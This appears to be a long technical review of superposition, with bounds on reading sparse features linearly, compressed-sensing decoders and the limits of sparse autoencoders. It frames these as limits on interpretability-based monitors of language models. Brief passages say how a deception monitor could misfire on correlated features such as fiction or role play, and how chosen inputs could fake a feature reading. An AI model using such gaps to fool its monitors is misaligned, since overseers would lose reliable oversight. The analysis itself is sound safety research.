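|vᵢ·h − fᵢ| < ε

for every feature and every f with at most k nonzero values, each between −1 and 1. Designers may choose both the feature directions and the reading directions freely, and there is no noise.

Random directions give an upper bound on the width. Fill W with entries of ±1/√d chosen by coin flips, and read each feature along its own direction. The chance that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2), and there are about m²/2 pairs. If no pair overlaps by more than μ = ε/k, then k active features together disturb any reading by less than ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds once

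d ≥ (2k²/ε²) · (2 ln m + ln(1/δ))

The width therefore grows as k² log m, so for a fixed k, the number of features can be exponential in the width.

The lower bound is harder to prove, because it must rule out cleverer designs than coin flips that might need far fewer dimensions. Suppose some design works in d dimensions. The entry Mᵢⱼ of M = VᵀW is the response of reading i to feature j. Feature j ≠ i disturbs reading i if |Mᵢⱼ| is above ε/k. If 2k features disturbed reading i, at least k of their entries would have the same sign. Switching on those k features while feature i is off would move reading i by more than ε, so the design would fail. Therefore, fewer than 2k features disturb each reading.

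Suppose we draw a dot for each feature and a line between two features if either disturbs the other. There are fewer than 2km lines, so each dot has fewer than 4k lines on average. By Turán's theorem, some set of at least m/(4k + 1) dots has no lines between its members. For a million features and k = 20, that is a group of more than 12,000 features that barely disturb one another.

A result by the mathematician Noga Alon finishes the argument. If an n × n matrix has ones on the diagonal and no other entry above μ in size, its rank is at least a constant times

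log n / (μ² log(1/μ))

Apply this to the part of M that belongs to the undisturbed group, where n is m/(4k + 1) and μ is about ε/k. (The diagonal entries are only within ε of 1, but rescaling the rows fixes that.) The rank can't exceed d, so for a fixed ε

d ≥ constant · (k²/log k) · log(m/k)

The proof needs ε to be above √5 · k^(3/2)/√m, which is 0.2 for a million features and k = 20.

Borobia and colleagues checked the k² requirement numerically by computing the exact limit for small layers with twice as many features as dimensions. For each feature, they used a linear programme to find the number of simultaneously active features at which some combination first makes every linear yes/no rule fail. For the worst feature in a random arrangement, this threshold rose from 3.2 at width 50 to 8.9 at width 400, where any eight active features were safe but some set of nine was not. The threshold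 grew as the width to the power 0.498, very close to the square root that a k² requirement implies. Training on the fourth power of the error raised it to 10.5 at width 400, but networks trained on ordinary squared error stayed near 1, so two active features could already be too many for their worst feature.

### Why a bias and an activation function help so little

Many practical decoders add a constant to each linear reading and pass the result through an increasing function, such as one that clips negative values to zero. The encoder of a standard sparse autoencoder works this way. Garg and colleagues prove that the lower bound still applies to such decoders when the features are binary and the task is only to identify which are on.

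An increasing function σ never reverses the order of its inputs, so if σ(vᵢ·h + b) is positive exactly when feature i is on, vᵢ·h must be higher in every "on" state than in every "off" state. A threshold on vᵢ·h would therefore distinguish the states equally well. Essentially the same counting argument applies to a threshold, because enough interfering features pushing in the same direction can raise the reading of an absent feature past any threshold that the feature alone would cross.

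Clipping raised R² from 1/2 to 0.99 in the one-dimensional example with two features because the linear reading already put the states in the right order on nearly all inputs, and only the values needed correcting. Clipping cannot fix a reading that gives some "off" state a higher value than an "on" state.

### Solving for the sparsest explanation

A decoder that works harder can avoid the k². In 2006 Candès, Romberg and Tao, and separately Donoho, published the founding results of compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a sparse list of numbers from few measurements. Their decoder looks at all lists of feature values that would produce the observed activation exactly, and picks the one with the smallest total size:

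minimise |f₁| + |f₂| + … + |fₘ| subject to Wf = h

For suitable W, this recovers every k-sparse f exactly with a width of about a constant times k · log(m/k). Finding the minimum takes far more computation per step than computing a weighted sum.

In the 120° example, suppose features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1. The lists of strengths that fit the resulting activation all have the form (1 + t, 1 + t, t). If strengths can't be negative, the smallest total is at t = 0, which gives the right answer, (1, 1, 0). If they can be negative, t = −1 gives (0, 0, −1), whose total, ignoring signs, is 1 instead of 2. The decoder then returns this sparser but wrong answer, with only feature 3 active.

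"Suitable" means that W roughly preserves the length of every sparse combination of features, a condition called restricted isometry. According to Vompa, the guarantee holds if W changes the squared length of any combination of up to 2k features by less than about 41%, and it weakens gradually as noise increases. Random matrices meet the condition with high probability. The three directions in the plane fail it once all three features can be active, even though they are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. Minimizing pairwise overlaps therefore does not guarantee restricted isometry, and testing the condition directly would mean checking every set of 2k columns.

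Garg and colleagues conclude that a network can store features linearly without making them linearly readable. At the same width, the optimising decoder can handle many more simultaneously active features than any fixed set of linear readings can.

### Most inputs instead of all of them

The k² arises because the readings must work on every combination of active features. In a bad combination, the overlaps all push a reading the same way and the interference grows in proportion to k. With random directions, the overlaps have random signs and mostly cancel, so the typical interference grows only as √k.

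Vompa turns this into a theorem. Fix any set of up to k active features, draw all the directions at random, and let the active values be anything up to 1 in size as long as they don't depend on the directions. Each overlap has variance 1/d, so the interference on a reading has variance at most k/d, and the chance that it reaches t is at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2k)). Adding up this chance over all m features and requiring the total to be at most δ gives

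d ≥ (2k / ((1 − α)²ε²)) · ln(2m/δ)

where α is the share of the tolerance set aside for noise. The width now grows as k · log m. Vompa compared a slightly sharper version of the estimate with simulations of up to 4,096 features in up to 512 dimensions, 40,000 trials per setting, and found close agreement where failures were rare.

To see the difference in numbers, take m = 1,000,000, k = 20, ε = 0.5, δ = 0.01 and no noise. Vompa's formula gives

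(2 · 20 / 0.25) · ln(2,000,000 / 0.01) = 160 × 19.11 ≈ 3,060

For the worst case, the coin-flip construction needs overlaps below 0.5/20 = 0.025, and

(2 / 0.025²) · (2 ln 1,000,000 + ln 100) = 3,200 × 32.24 ≈ 103,000

The figure of 103,000 is what one proof guarantees, and a more careful count lowers it. There are about e²³⁴ ways to choose 20 features from a million. Extending Vompa's bound to all of them, with every pattern of signs, raises the logarithm from 19 to about 266 and the width to about 43,000, which is still below 103,000. The second factor of k comes from the number of combinations, whose logarithm is roughly k · log(m/k).

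| Decoder | Inputs on which it must succeed | Width, up to constants | Worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | every k-sparse input | k² log m is enough; (k²/log k) · log(m/k) is necessary | 103,000 is enough (43,000 with the careful count) |
| Linear map, bias and increasing function, yes/no only | every k-sparse binary input | same lower bound | no explicit figure |
| One linear map, random directions | a fixed active set, with probability 1 − δ | k log m is enough | 3,060 is enough |
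| Sparse optimisation | every k-sparse input | k log(m/k) is enough | 216 times a constant |

The 1% failure probability means that, at a given step, there is at most a 1% chance that any of the million readings is off by 0.5 or more. In a 500-token answer, that could happen about five times. Greater reliability needs little extra width because δ appears inside a logarithm. Reducing the failure rate to one in a million steps takes about 4,530 dimensions. A monitor that reads only one named feature doesn't have to add up the risk over a million features, so for a 1% failure probability it needs (2k/ε²) · ln(2/δ), or about 850 dimensions, however many other features the network represents.

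The probability also covers the random draw of the directions, but a given network has only one set of directions, so the guarantee for a single network is weaker. Averaged over possible draws, at most 1% of active sets fail, so at most one draw in ten can have more than 10% of its active sets fail.

Even at realistic widths, some rare combinations of active features make an inactive feature look active. With a million random directions in 4,096 dimensions, the 20 features that overlap most with a given feature have an average overlap of about 0.068. If those 20 are on and the given feature is off, it still reads about 1.35. Those 20 would almost never all be on by chance. Someone who could choose the inputs might search for one that activates them all, but nobody knows whether any real text would activate such an arbitrary set.

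### Reliable yes/no readings with an R² near zero

At width 4,096, a linear readout of a million uncorrelated features of equal variance can reach an average R² of at most 0.004, which is complete failure by the usual standards for a probe. Vompa's bound nevertheless puts the chance that any reading is off by 0.5 or more at about 1 in 65,000 per step, which is excellent for a monitor that has to detect which features are on.

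Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, and 20 of the million are on at a time. Readings of inactive features then vary around 0 with a standard deviation of √(20/4,096) ≈ 0.07, and readings of active features vary around 1 by about the same amount. A threshold of 0.5 is about seven standard deviations from both 0 and 1.

R² compares the squared error with the feature's variance, and a feature that is on once in 50,000 steps has a variance of 0.00002. The squared error of the reading is about 0.0049, or 244 times as much, so R² is about −243. Nearly all of this error comes from harmless jitter on the 49,999 steps when the feature is off. Multiplying the reading by 0.004 almost eliminates the jitter and raises R² to 0.004, the highest value that rescaling can give. An active feature then reads 0.004 and an inactive one reads 0 give or take 0.0003, so the two are exactly as easy to tell apart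 as before. Applying the threshold, a nonlinear step, to the original reading raises R² to almost 1.

The yes/no readings need active features to be strong. If a feature turns on at a strength of 0.3, the threshold has to drop to about 0.15, only two standard deviations above zero. About 1.6% of the "off" steps would then cross it. Since the feature is on once in 50,000 steps, that would produce around 800 false alarms for each real event.

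### Which assumptions hold in trained networks

The number of features active at once in a real network, and their strengths, are uncertain, so the 20 in the worked case is only an illustration. With m = 34 million and k = 300, roughly as in the largest sparse autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, and all active values equal to 1, Vompa's formula gives a requirement of about 54,000 dimensions, while Llama-3.3-70B has 8,192. But active values are rarely equal, and the interference depends on the sum of their squares. If a few strong features dominate, the effective k is much smaller and a monitor can read those features easily. Their interference may then hide the weak features, unless the decoder first finds the strong ones, subtracts their contributions and reads again, as some nonlinear methods do.

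The directions in trained networks aren't random, though on one measure they differ only modestly from random ones. Borobia and colleagues calculated the least average squared interference that any linear readings could achieve for 40 published sets of directions, 24 from sparse autoencoders and 16 from the MLP weights of one model. This minimum was 0.6% to 20% above the theoretical floor, while random directions came within 0.05% of it. If the interference on every feature rose by 20%, the width in the worked case would go from 3,060 to about 3,670.

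A few features are much harder to read than the rest, and they account for most of the excess in the average. For each set, Borobia and colleagues also computed a number of active features at which every linear yes/no rule for some feature is certain to fail on some input. This number was between 13 and 45, which is 4 to 40 lower than for random directions. At the sparsities these dictionaries normally use, even random directions have no worst-case guarantee, so any success in practice must come from typical inputs being easier than the worst ones. The unevenness seems to come from what the network has learned, since autoencoders trained in the same way on a randomly initialised copy of one small model stayed within 0.7% of the floor, though this comparison used only one pair of models. The measurements also treat every latent as a feature, including any that never activate.

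Independence is probably the most doubtful assumption. Vompa's theorem requires the choice of active features to be independent of their directions, so that positive and negative interference cancel. In the autoencoders of Prieto and colleagues, words that occur together had similar directions, and researchers have seen similar clusters in language models. Suppose ten active features each overlap by 0.1 with an inactive relative. Together they push its reading to 1, the same reading it would have if it were active. Under the theorem's assumption, interference from ten features at width 4,096 would have a standard deviation of 0.05. A monitor for deception might face this problem with fiction, sarcasm and role play. Better reading directions could remove some of the interference, but nobody has measured how much remains in a large model, and Vompa calls the link between the theorem and language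 models speculative.

The worked case also left out noise. The autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet left at most about a third of the variance unexplained. If a residual of that size were spread evenly over all directions, it would act like ten more active features in addition to the 20 already active, and raise the required width from 3,060 to about 4,590. If it were concentrated in a few directions, it would ruin some readings and leave others unaffected.

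Finally, all these decoders assume that W is correct. If each direction the monitor uses has a cosine of 0.9 with the true one, which would count as a good match, then 19% of each active feature's squared length lies outside the monitor's direction for it. A sparse optimiser has to treat that part as noise or explain it with features that aren't active.

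## Finding unknown features: what sparse autoencoders recover and miss

The decoders discussed so far start from a list of the true feature directions, which nobody has for a trained language model. Researchers have only a large collection of activations. They assume each activation is roughly Wf, where f has few nonzero values, and have to estimate the directions in W and the values in f together, usually with a sparse autoencoder. They mostly judge the autoencoder by how well it reconstructs the activations, but good reconstruction is weak evidence that it has found the right directions.

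### Encoder, sparsity rule and decoder

For an activation h, an SAE with D latents computes

z = σ(W_enc (h − b_dec) + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder W_enc computes one weighted sum of h for each latent, and the sparsity rule σ sets most of the results to zero. The decoder W_dec has one column of d numbers per latent, which is that latent's direction. It multiplies each active latent's column by the latent's value and adds the results. The two b's are constants that the SAE learns in training.

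In the original design, σ clips negative values to zero, and the λ penalty in the training loss shrinks the values of active latents. If the activation is f times a single latent's direction, of length 1, training minimises (f − z)² + λz. The minimum is at z = f − λ/2, so the latent's value is too low by λ/2 whenever it is active. Newer designs drop the penalty on size. A JumpReLU SAE leaves a value unchanged if it exceeds a learned threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values for each input, while a BatchTopK SAE keeps the largest values across a whole batch, so k is the average number kept per input. Some shrinkage remains. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) found that Gemma Scope, a published set of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, reconstructs activations as vectors about 10% too short.

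Large dictionaries also contain many latents that do nothing. Templeton and colleagues call a latent dead if it is never active in a sample of ten million tokens. By this test, about 2% of the latents were dead in their SAE with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million and 65% in the one with 34 million, which leaves nearly 12 million live ones. They expect better training to lower these shares. (A latent for something that turns up once in a hundred million tokens would usually count as dead too.)

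### A perfect rebuild with the wrong features

A dictionary can reconstruct every activation perfectly without revealing anything about the network. One such dictionary gives each of the d coordinates two latents, one for positive values and one for negative values. The encoder sets negative latents to zero, and the decoder recovers the coordinate from whichever latent remains. This takes 16,384 latents for Llama-3.3-70B, and the same construction explains 100% of the variance in any network, trained or random. Only the sparsity requirement excludes it, because about 8,192 latents are active on every token.

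Even with the true directions in the decoder, a good rebuild can hide wrong feature values. If f̂ is the SAE's estimate of f, the rebuild error is

‖Wf − Wf̂‖² = ‖W(f − f̂)‖²

so a mistake in the feature values costs nothing if W maps it to zero. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, give two small examples, the first two rows below. The third row is the case of two equally active features from the 120° arrangement described earlier. In each row, the SAE reads along the true directions and clips negative values. The errors are sums of squares.

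| Three directions in a plane | True values | SAE's values | Rebuild error | Error in feature values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One on its own axis, two opposite each other | 0.5, 1.0, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 0 | 1.28 |
| 120° apart | 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.3, 0, 0 | 0.03 | 0.50 |
| 120° apart | 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the rebuild is perfect, but one feature is missing and the strongest feature looks weaker than the one on its own axis. Cui and colleagues prove that, for directions arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons, an SAE with the true directions has the lowest possible rebuild error, so training to reduce that error does not correct the values. They show full recovery only in the limit where features are so rare that two are almost never active together. As a partial remedy, they suggest giving less weight in the loss to coordinates that mix more features.

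The result is narrower than it sounds, because only the third row shows an error specific to the SAE: a better decoder gets 1, 1, 0 from the same activation. In the first two rows, other feature values produce the same activation, so no decoder could recover the true values from the activation alone. The theorem also leaves out the sparsity penalty, and it can't hold as stated for every dictionary size it covers. For example, with four latents in the plane, the up-and-down dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly and does better than the true directions.

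### When only one dictionary fits

Sparsity singles out the true directions under the right conditions. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume that every activation is exactly a weighted sum of at most k out of m directions, with nonnegative weights, and they call the features atoms. They also assume that no combination of up to 2k directions nearly cancels out, which is one half of the restricted isometry condition from compressed sensing.

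The inputs must also be varied. For any k atoms, the inputs that involve only those atoms must combine them in so many different proportions that no finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all of these inputs. With k = 2, this fails if "tree" and "sidewalk" always occur together at equal strength, because one merged direction would then describe all of those inputs.

Suppose a second dictionary meets the same isometry condition and also reconstructs every activation exactly. If it has m directions and uses at most k per input, it is the original dictionary with its directions possibly reordered. If it has fewer than m directions, it must use at least 2k of them on some input. Whatever its size, it must use at least k directions on some input.

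The doubling is easy to see for k = 1, where every activation is a multiple of a single atom. A rival with fewer directions cannot have one along each atom's line, so it needs two directions for at least one input. Peng and colleagues illustrate the general case with someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day and coins "sidewalktree" to save space in a small vocabulary. To mention a tree on its own, this person needs "sidewalktree" plus a word for "no sidewalk". The proof links each atom to the rival directions needed to rebuild it. If the rival always uses fewer than 2k directions, any group of atoms is linked to at least as many rival directions as there are atoms in the group. By Hall's theorem on matchings, each atom can then be paired with a different rival direction, so the rival has at least m directions.

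The theorem does not exclude rivals with more than m directions that use k or more of them per input. Nobody knows m or k for a language model, so an SAE could easily be such a rival. The richness condition is also an idealisation. When k is 2 or more, no finite set of texts strictly satisfies it, because finitely many lines, one through each input, cover all the inputs. A bigger problem is that some features imply others. Every mention of the Golden Gate Bridge is also a mention of a bridge, so these two features can't occur in all the required combinations. Finally, the theorem shows that an exact sparse decomposition would be unique if there were one. Peng and colleagues stress that it does not prove that atoms exist.

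A further theorem, meant to make the theory testable, covers SAEs with fewer latents than there are atoms. Suppose the SAE has a suitable sparsity, its error is within a constant factor of the best possible, and, for any two atoms, each sometimes occurs without the other. The SAE then approximately recovers the most common atoms in its training data, and a larger SAE recovers more atoms. A version for hierarchies predicts that a large enough SAE contains both "bridge" and "Golden Gate Bridge".

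Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a passage of text into a single vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the features in SAEs with roughly 4,000 latents had a match in every one of the five larger sizes. SAEs trained on different kinds of data shared 26–59% of their features. The overlap for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of largest variance, was mostly 0% and never above 15%. Some broad features disappeared as the SAEs grew and reappeared in still larger ones, as the theory predicts.

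These results are hard to reconcile with the common view that SAE features split into finer ones as the dictionary grows. But two SAEs' features can also match because the same training objective produces the same artefact in both, and embedding models may be easier cases than the middle layers of a model that generates text. Earlier researchers had found that SAEs differing only in their random initialization learn partly different features. Comparing how SAEs behave won't settle the matter either. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is subtitled *Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility*.

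### One pass or several

A standard SAE encoder processes the activation in a single pass, so the limits on linear readings apply to it, as Vompa points out. An encoder that makes several passes can avoid some of these limits.

Matching pursuit is the simplest such method. It finds the latent that best matches the activation, subtracts that latent's contribution, and repeats on what is left. In the 120° arrangement with true values 1, 1, 0, a single pass gives 0.5, 0.5, 0. Matching pursuit first gives feature 1 the value 0.5 and subtracts its contribution. The reading for feature 2 is then 0.75, because less of feature 1 is interfering with it. After that contribution is subtracted too, the third step raises feature 1 to 0.875, and the fourth raises feature 2 to about 0.94. Feature 3 stays at zero, and the other two keep approaching 1.

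An SAE that learns its dictionary with an encoder of this kind is called an MP-SAE. Vompa's IHT-SAE (for iterative hard thresholding) starts from an ordinary one-pass estimate. At each iteration, it computes what the estimate fails to rebuild, uses that to correct all the values at once, and keeps the k largest. Matching pursuit needs about one step per active feature, whereas the number of IHT iterations doesn't depend on k.

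Vompa compared the designs on CLIP, an image model, and on Qwen3-4B, a language model, with 32 active latents and a dictionary four times the model's width. The added loss is how much worse the model's predictions become when the rebuilt activations replace the real ones.

| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, variance explained | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
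| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.9989 | 0.100 |
| IHT, 4 iterations | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.9989 | 0.098 |
| IHT, 16 iterations | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.9988 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.9990 | 0.041 |

Both iterative designs helped on CLIP. On Qwen3-4B, matching pursuit cut the added loss by more than half, but 16 iterations of IHT left it higher than a single pass did. Vompa attributes this to a few very large values that dominate the language model's activations. Matching pursuit removes those first, so they no longer distort the smaller ones. The Qwen3-4B test used only simple children's stories, so the size of the gain may not carry over to ordinary text.

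### Tests with known answers

In the tests on artificial data mentioned earlier, Korznikov and colleagues drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made 20 features active on average. They gave every SAE the correct number of latents and the correct sparsity, and counted a direction as recovered if some latent had a cosine above 0.8 with it. When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. JumpReLU SAEs also recovered almost none, as did Matryoshka SAEs, which nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones. A TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of the directions.

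Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to the TopK rule, which allows exactly 20 latents to be active on each input and so leaves less room for alternative solutions than requiring only an average of 20. The rule worked even though 20 was the wrong number for most inputs, since the true number of active features varied with a standard deviation of about 4.5.

This test is hard because random interference has a standard deviation of √(20/100) ≈ 0.45, compared with 0.07 for the same number of active features at width 4,096. The compressed-sensing formula requires 20 · ln(3,200/20) ≈ 102 dimensions times a constant, and only 100 are available. If one design had not succeeded almost completely, failure might have looked like a mathematical limit.

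TopK recovered fewer features when some were much rarer than others, as they are in real text. When frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000, it recovered 43% of the features, while the other three designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Learning a very rare feature does little to reduce an SAE's reconstruction error, but a monitor for rare events may need those features.

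*SynthSAEBench* (2026) makes the artificial data more like language. Shi and colleagues describe its generator, which has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with hierarchies, correlations and a few very common features. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, so they can't recover everything. The benchmark pairs latents with features one to one and averages the cosines:

score = (1 / min(D, m)) · Σ |cosine of each matched pair|

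A latent between two similar features can count as a match for both under Korznikov and colleagues' rule, but for only one here. SAEs reached average cosines between 0.56 and 0.79 on this kind of data, which cannot be compared with a recovery rate of 43%. The number of active latents that gives the best directions also differs from the number that gives the best on/off pattern.

The benchmark also weakens the case for iterative encoders. SAEs with matching pursuit reconstructed the activations well but recovered features poorly. According to Shi and colleagues, these SAEs' encoders use the overlaps between true directions to improve reconstruction without learning the directions themselves. A flexible encoder can reconstruct activations well even with a bad dictionary, so training does less to correct the dictionary. For a monitor that already has good directions, however, the extra passes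 are an advantage.

Trained language models have no answer key, but a deliberately bad SAE provides a baseline. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B while holding parts of them at random values. In one version, each latent's direction had to keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. Such baselines scored close to fully trained SAEs on standard evaluations:

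| Evaluation | Baselines with random parts | Fully trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Interpretability of latents, scored automatically | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Detecting named concepts with few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Targeted changes to what the model outputs | 0.73 | 0.72 |

Good scores on these evaluations are therefore poor evidence that an SAE has learned the network's own features. Trained SAEs may still learn something, since Shi and colleagues note that frozen random dictionaries are worse than trained SAEs at controlling a model on a specific task with a few edits.

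Board games are a middle case, because the network is trained and the correct board is known for every position. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs on a transformer that had learned chess from lists of moves. Shi and colleagues report that the best SAEs scored 0.48 on coverage, which measures how well single latents detect individual board properties, such as a knight on a given square. Linear probes on the same activations scored 0.98, and SAEs trained on a network with random weights scored 0.11. The SAEs trained on the chess network had therefore picked up a good deal of what it had learned, but much less than the probes could detect.

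The SAEs did better at reconstructing the board from several latents together, though their score of 0.85 was still below the probes' 0.98. But SAEs can also score well by picking up surface features of the text. At the first layer, where probes found little board information, SAEs still scored 0.52 because many pieces stand on their starting squares. Leaving those squares out lowered the score to 0.01.

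The comparison favours probes, since someone had labelled every property in advance. A probe is therefore probably the better choice for monitoring a property that someone can name and label. An SAE is useful when nobody knows what to look for, which is also when a missing latent is hardest to notice.

### What the rebuild leaves out

The residual gives some idea of what an SAE missed in a large model. Engels and colleagues studied the residuals of published SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and found them surprisingly predictable. A linear probe on the original activation explained 70–95% of the variance in the residual's squared length, and a linear map from the activation explained 15–72% of the variance in the residual itself. Larger SAEs also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

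Missed features would produce this kind of predictability. Suppose the residual is a sum of perpendicular directions y₁, y₂, … of length 1, each of them either off or on at a fixed strength sᵢ. Its squared length is then the sum of sᵢ² over the active ones. A probe with the weights

a = s₁y₁ + s₂y₂ + …

gives exactly this number, because each active feature contributes sᵢ · sᵢ to the reading. If the directions overlap slightly or the strengths vary, the prediction is still good.

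Engels and colleagues call the part of the residual that a linear map predicts the linear error, and the rest the nonlinear error. At the middle layers of the Gemma models, with the number of active latents held at about 60, the linear error shrinks as the dictionary grows. That is what one would expect if larger dictionaries contain more of the missing features. The nonlinear error stays about the same. The unexplained share of the variance is therefore well described by

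unexplained share ≈ a + b · D^(−c)

where D is the number of latents and a is a floor that remains however large D gets. In their fit for Gemma 2 9B, the floor lies above the nonlinear error, so some linear error appears to remain too.

The floor may exist because the SAE gets the directions and values of its latents slightly wrong, which a larger dictionary doesn't fix. It may instead exist because the activations contain something that no sparse sum captures well, such as noise or information that isn't stored along fixed directions.

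To tell these apart, Engels and colleagues made artificial activations from an SAE's output, which is a sparse sum by construction. Adding noise to these activations, to represent unstructured content, mostly raised the part of the linear error that never goes away. Adding noise to their reconstruction, to represent the SAE's mistakes, mostly raised the nonlinear error. If real activations behave the same way, the SAE causes most of the constant nonlinear error and unstructured content accounts for the rest of the floor, so both readings are partly right. The evidence isn't strong, because the same procedure failed when they used random directions instead of ones an SAE had learned.

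The encoder seems to cause only a little of this error. When Engels and colleagues kept the dictionary fixed and searched for better latent values with an algorithm related to matching pursuit, the unexplained variance fell by 3–5% and the nonlinear error barely changed. Allowing more active latents did reduce the nonlinear error, so at least part of the error floor depends on how many active latents researchers choose to allow.

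No theorem gives the value of a, and for dictionaries of unlimited size the true floor is zero. A large enough dictionary has a direction close to every possible activation, so a single latent is enough to approximate any of them. At width 4,096, reducing the unexplained share to 19% for every possible activation in this way takes more than 10^1,400 latents, which is too many to build. Any lasting floor must therefore come from limits on the dictionary's size or on training. A bound for dictionaries of realistic size would need to assume how much of a real activation is unstructured, which is what the floor is meant to measure.

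The fit also doesn't clearly establish that the unexplained variance has a floor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that SAEs with 16,000, 128,000 and 1 million latents leave 30%, 25% and 22% of the variance unexplained. A curve with a floor of 17.5% passes through all three points. A power law with no floor, drawn through the first and last points, gives 25.7% at the middle point, only 0.7 percentage points too high. At 8 million latents, the curve with a floor predicts 20.2% and the power law predicts 18.8%.

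### Small errors with large effects

Variance explained weights every direction equally, although a network may respond much more strongly to some directions than to others. For a small error δ in an activation, the output changes by approximately Jδ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the output with respect to the activation. Suppose 95% of the error's variance lies in directions that the network passes to the output without changing their size, and 5% lies in directions that it amplifies tenfold. Amplifying an error tenfold multiplies its square by 100, so the two parts contribute to the squared change in the output in the ratio 95 to 500. The 5% therefore causes 84% of the squared change.

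Vompa's figures for Qwen3-4B are consistent with this. The one-pass SAE and the matching-pursuit SAE explained nearly the same share of the variance (99.89% and 99.90%), but the first added 0.100 to the loss and the second added 0.041. If a few very large values account for nearly all the variance, an SAE can explain over 99% of it by reconstructing those values and little else. Shi and colleagues also cite published cases in which the directions with the most variance differ from the ones that affect behaviour.

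When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error back into Gemma 2 9B, however, the model's predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of the part they added. They also describe a 2024 finding that replacing activations with an SAE's reconstructions seemed to do more damage than random errors of the same size. The difference disappeared when researchers used more realistic errors for comparison, in the direction of the difference between two real activations.

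Proportionality on average does not guarantee that a monitor for one particular feature will work. A rare feature adds almost nothing to the average loss or to the variance, so an SAE can omit it without visibly changing either score.

### Counting features nobody has listed

The width formulas for reading features need the number of features m, which nobody knows for a language model. Counting latents doesn't help much, since researchers choose the size of the dictionary and many latents may be dead. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a count that takes account of how much the network uses each latent. Let pᵢ be latent i's share of all latent activity, added up over many inputs. The effective number of features is

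F = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

which is the exponential of the entropy of the shares. Four latents with equal shares give F = 4. If one has 70% of the activity and the others have 10% each, F is about 2.6. Dividing F by the number of neurons in the layer gives their measure of superposition, and a value above 1 is supposed to mean that features have to share dimensions. In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true degree of superposition.

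Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could hold the features without interference. This doesn't follow from the formula. If the four features in the uneven example vary independently, a linear decoder needs four dimensions to keep them apart, not 2.6. Entropy limits how briefly one can record which feature occurred, but it doesn't determine how many dimensions are needed to read each feature separately.

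F also depends on the SAE. If the SAE splits one feature evenly between two latents, that feature counts as two. Even a dictionary of random directions has an F, although it has found no features. And because F weights features by their activity, a million rare features barely change it, so it can be far below m. F is more useful for comparing layers or stages of training with the same type of SAE. For example, Bereska and colleagues found that F fell sharply when a small network that had memorised its training examples suddenly learned the general rule behind them.

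## Explaining the computation: limits beyond reading the state

A perfect list of the active features would still leave out what the network does with them. Suppose a layer represents 1,000 on/off features, and the next layer detects when certain pairs are on together, such as "French" and "legal text". The activation doesn't show which of the 499,500 possible pairs the network detects, because that depends on the weights. Watching the network run reveals this only slowly. If 20 features are on at each step, a step contains 190 pairs, so seeing every pair once takes at least 2,629 steps. With a million features and still 20 on at each step, it takes at least 2.6 billion steps.

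Anyone with access to the network can copy the weights as exactly as the activations, so they have all the information about the computation. The hard part is turning it into an explanation that people can understand and that holds beyond the inputs tested.

### Counting what a network can compute

*On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) studies how large a network must be to compute with overlapping features. Its main task has m on/off inputs and m′ outputs, and each output is the AND of two of the inputs. For example, output 1 might be "French and legal text" and output 2 "French and poetry". A single architecture must be able to perform every such task, with only its parameters changing between tasks.

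The proof counts tasks. Take any list of m′ different pairs. It has m′! possible orders, and each order is a separate task, because output 1 then has to report a different pair. Two such tasks always disagree on some input, so they can't share the same parameters. B bits of parameters have only 2^B possible settings, so 2^B must be at least m′!, which means

B ≥ log₂(m′!) ≈ m′ log₂ m′ − 1.44 m′

For a million outputs, this is about 18.5 million bits. The argument doesn't depend on the activation function or the wiring.

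A network with a fixed number of layers L, each an n × n matrix with b bits per weight, has about L·b·n² bits, so n must be at least of order √(m′ log m′). With one matrix of 16-bit weights, a million outputs need at least 1,075 neurons. Just storing m′ features can take only on the order of log m′ dimensions. An 8,192 × 8,192 matrix of 16-bit weights can handle at most about 45 million outputs in arbitrary order.

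Allowing mistakes doesn't change the bound much. If a network may be wrong on a fraction ε of the inputs, two tasks can use the same parameters only if they differ on at most a fraction 2ε of the inputs. Adler and Shavit therefore count a set of tasks in which every two differ on more inputs than that, as in an error-correcting code, and still get a bound of order m′ log m′ bits.

The order of the outputs matters more. A real network can put its features in any order, as long as later layers can read them. If only the set of pairs matters, choosing a million pairs from 10,000 inputs takes about 7 million bits instead of 18.5 million. This also limits explanations, since a complete account of which pairs the network checks has to distinguish that set from every other possible set. For nearly all sets, the account will be at least 0.9 MB long, about the length of a long novel.

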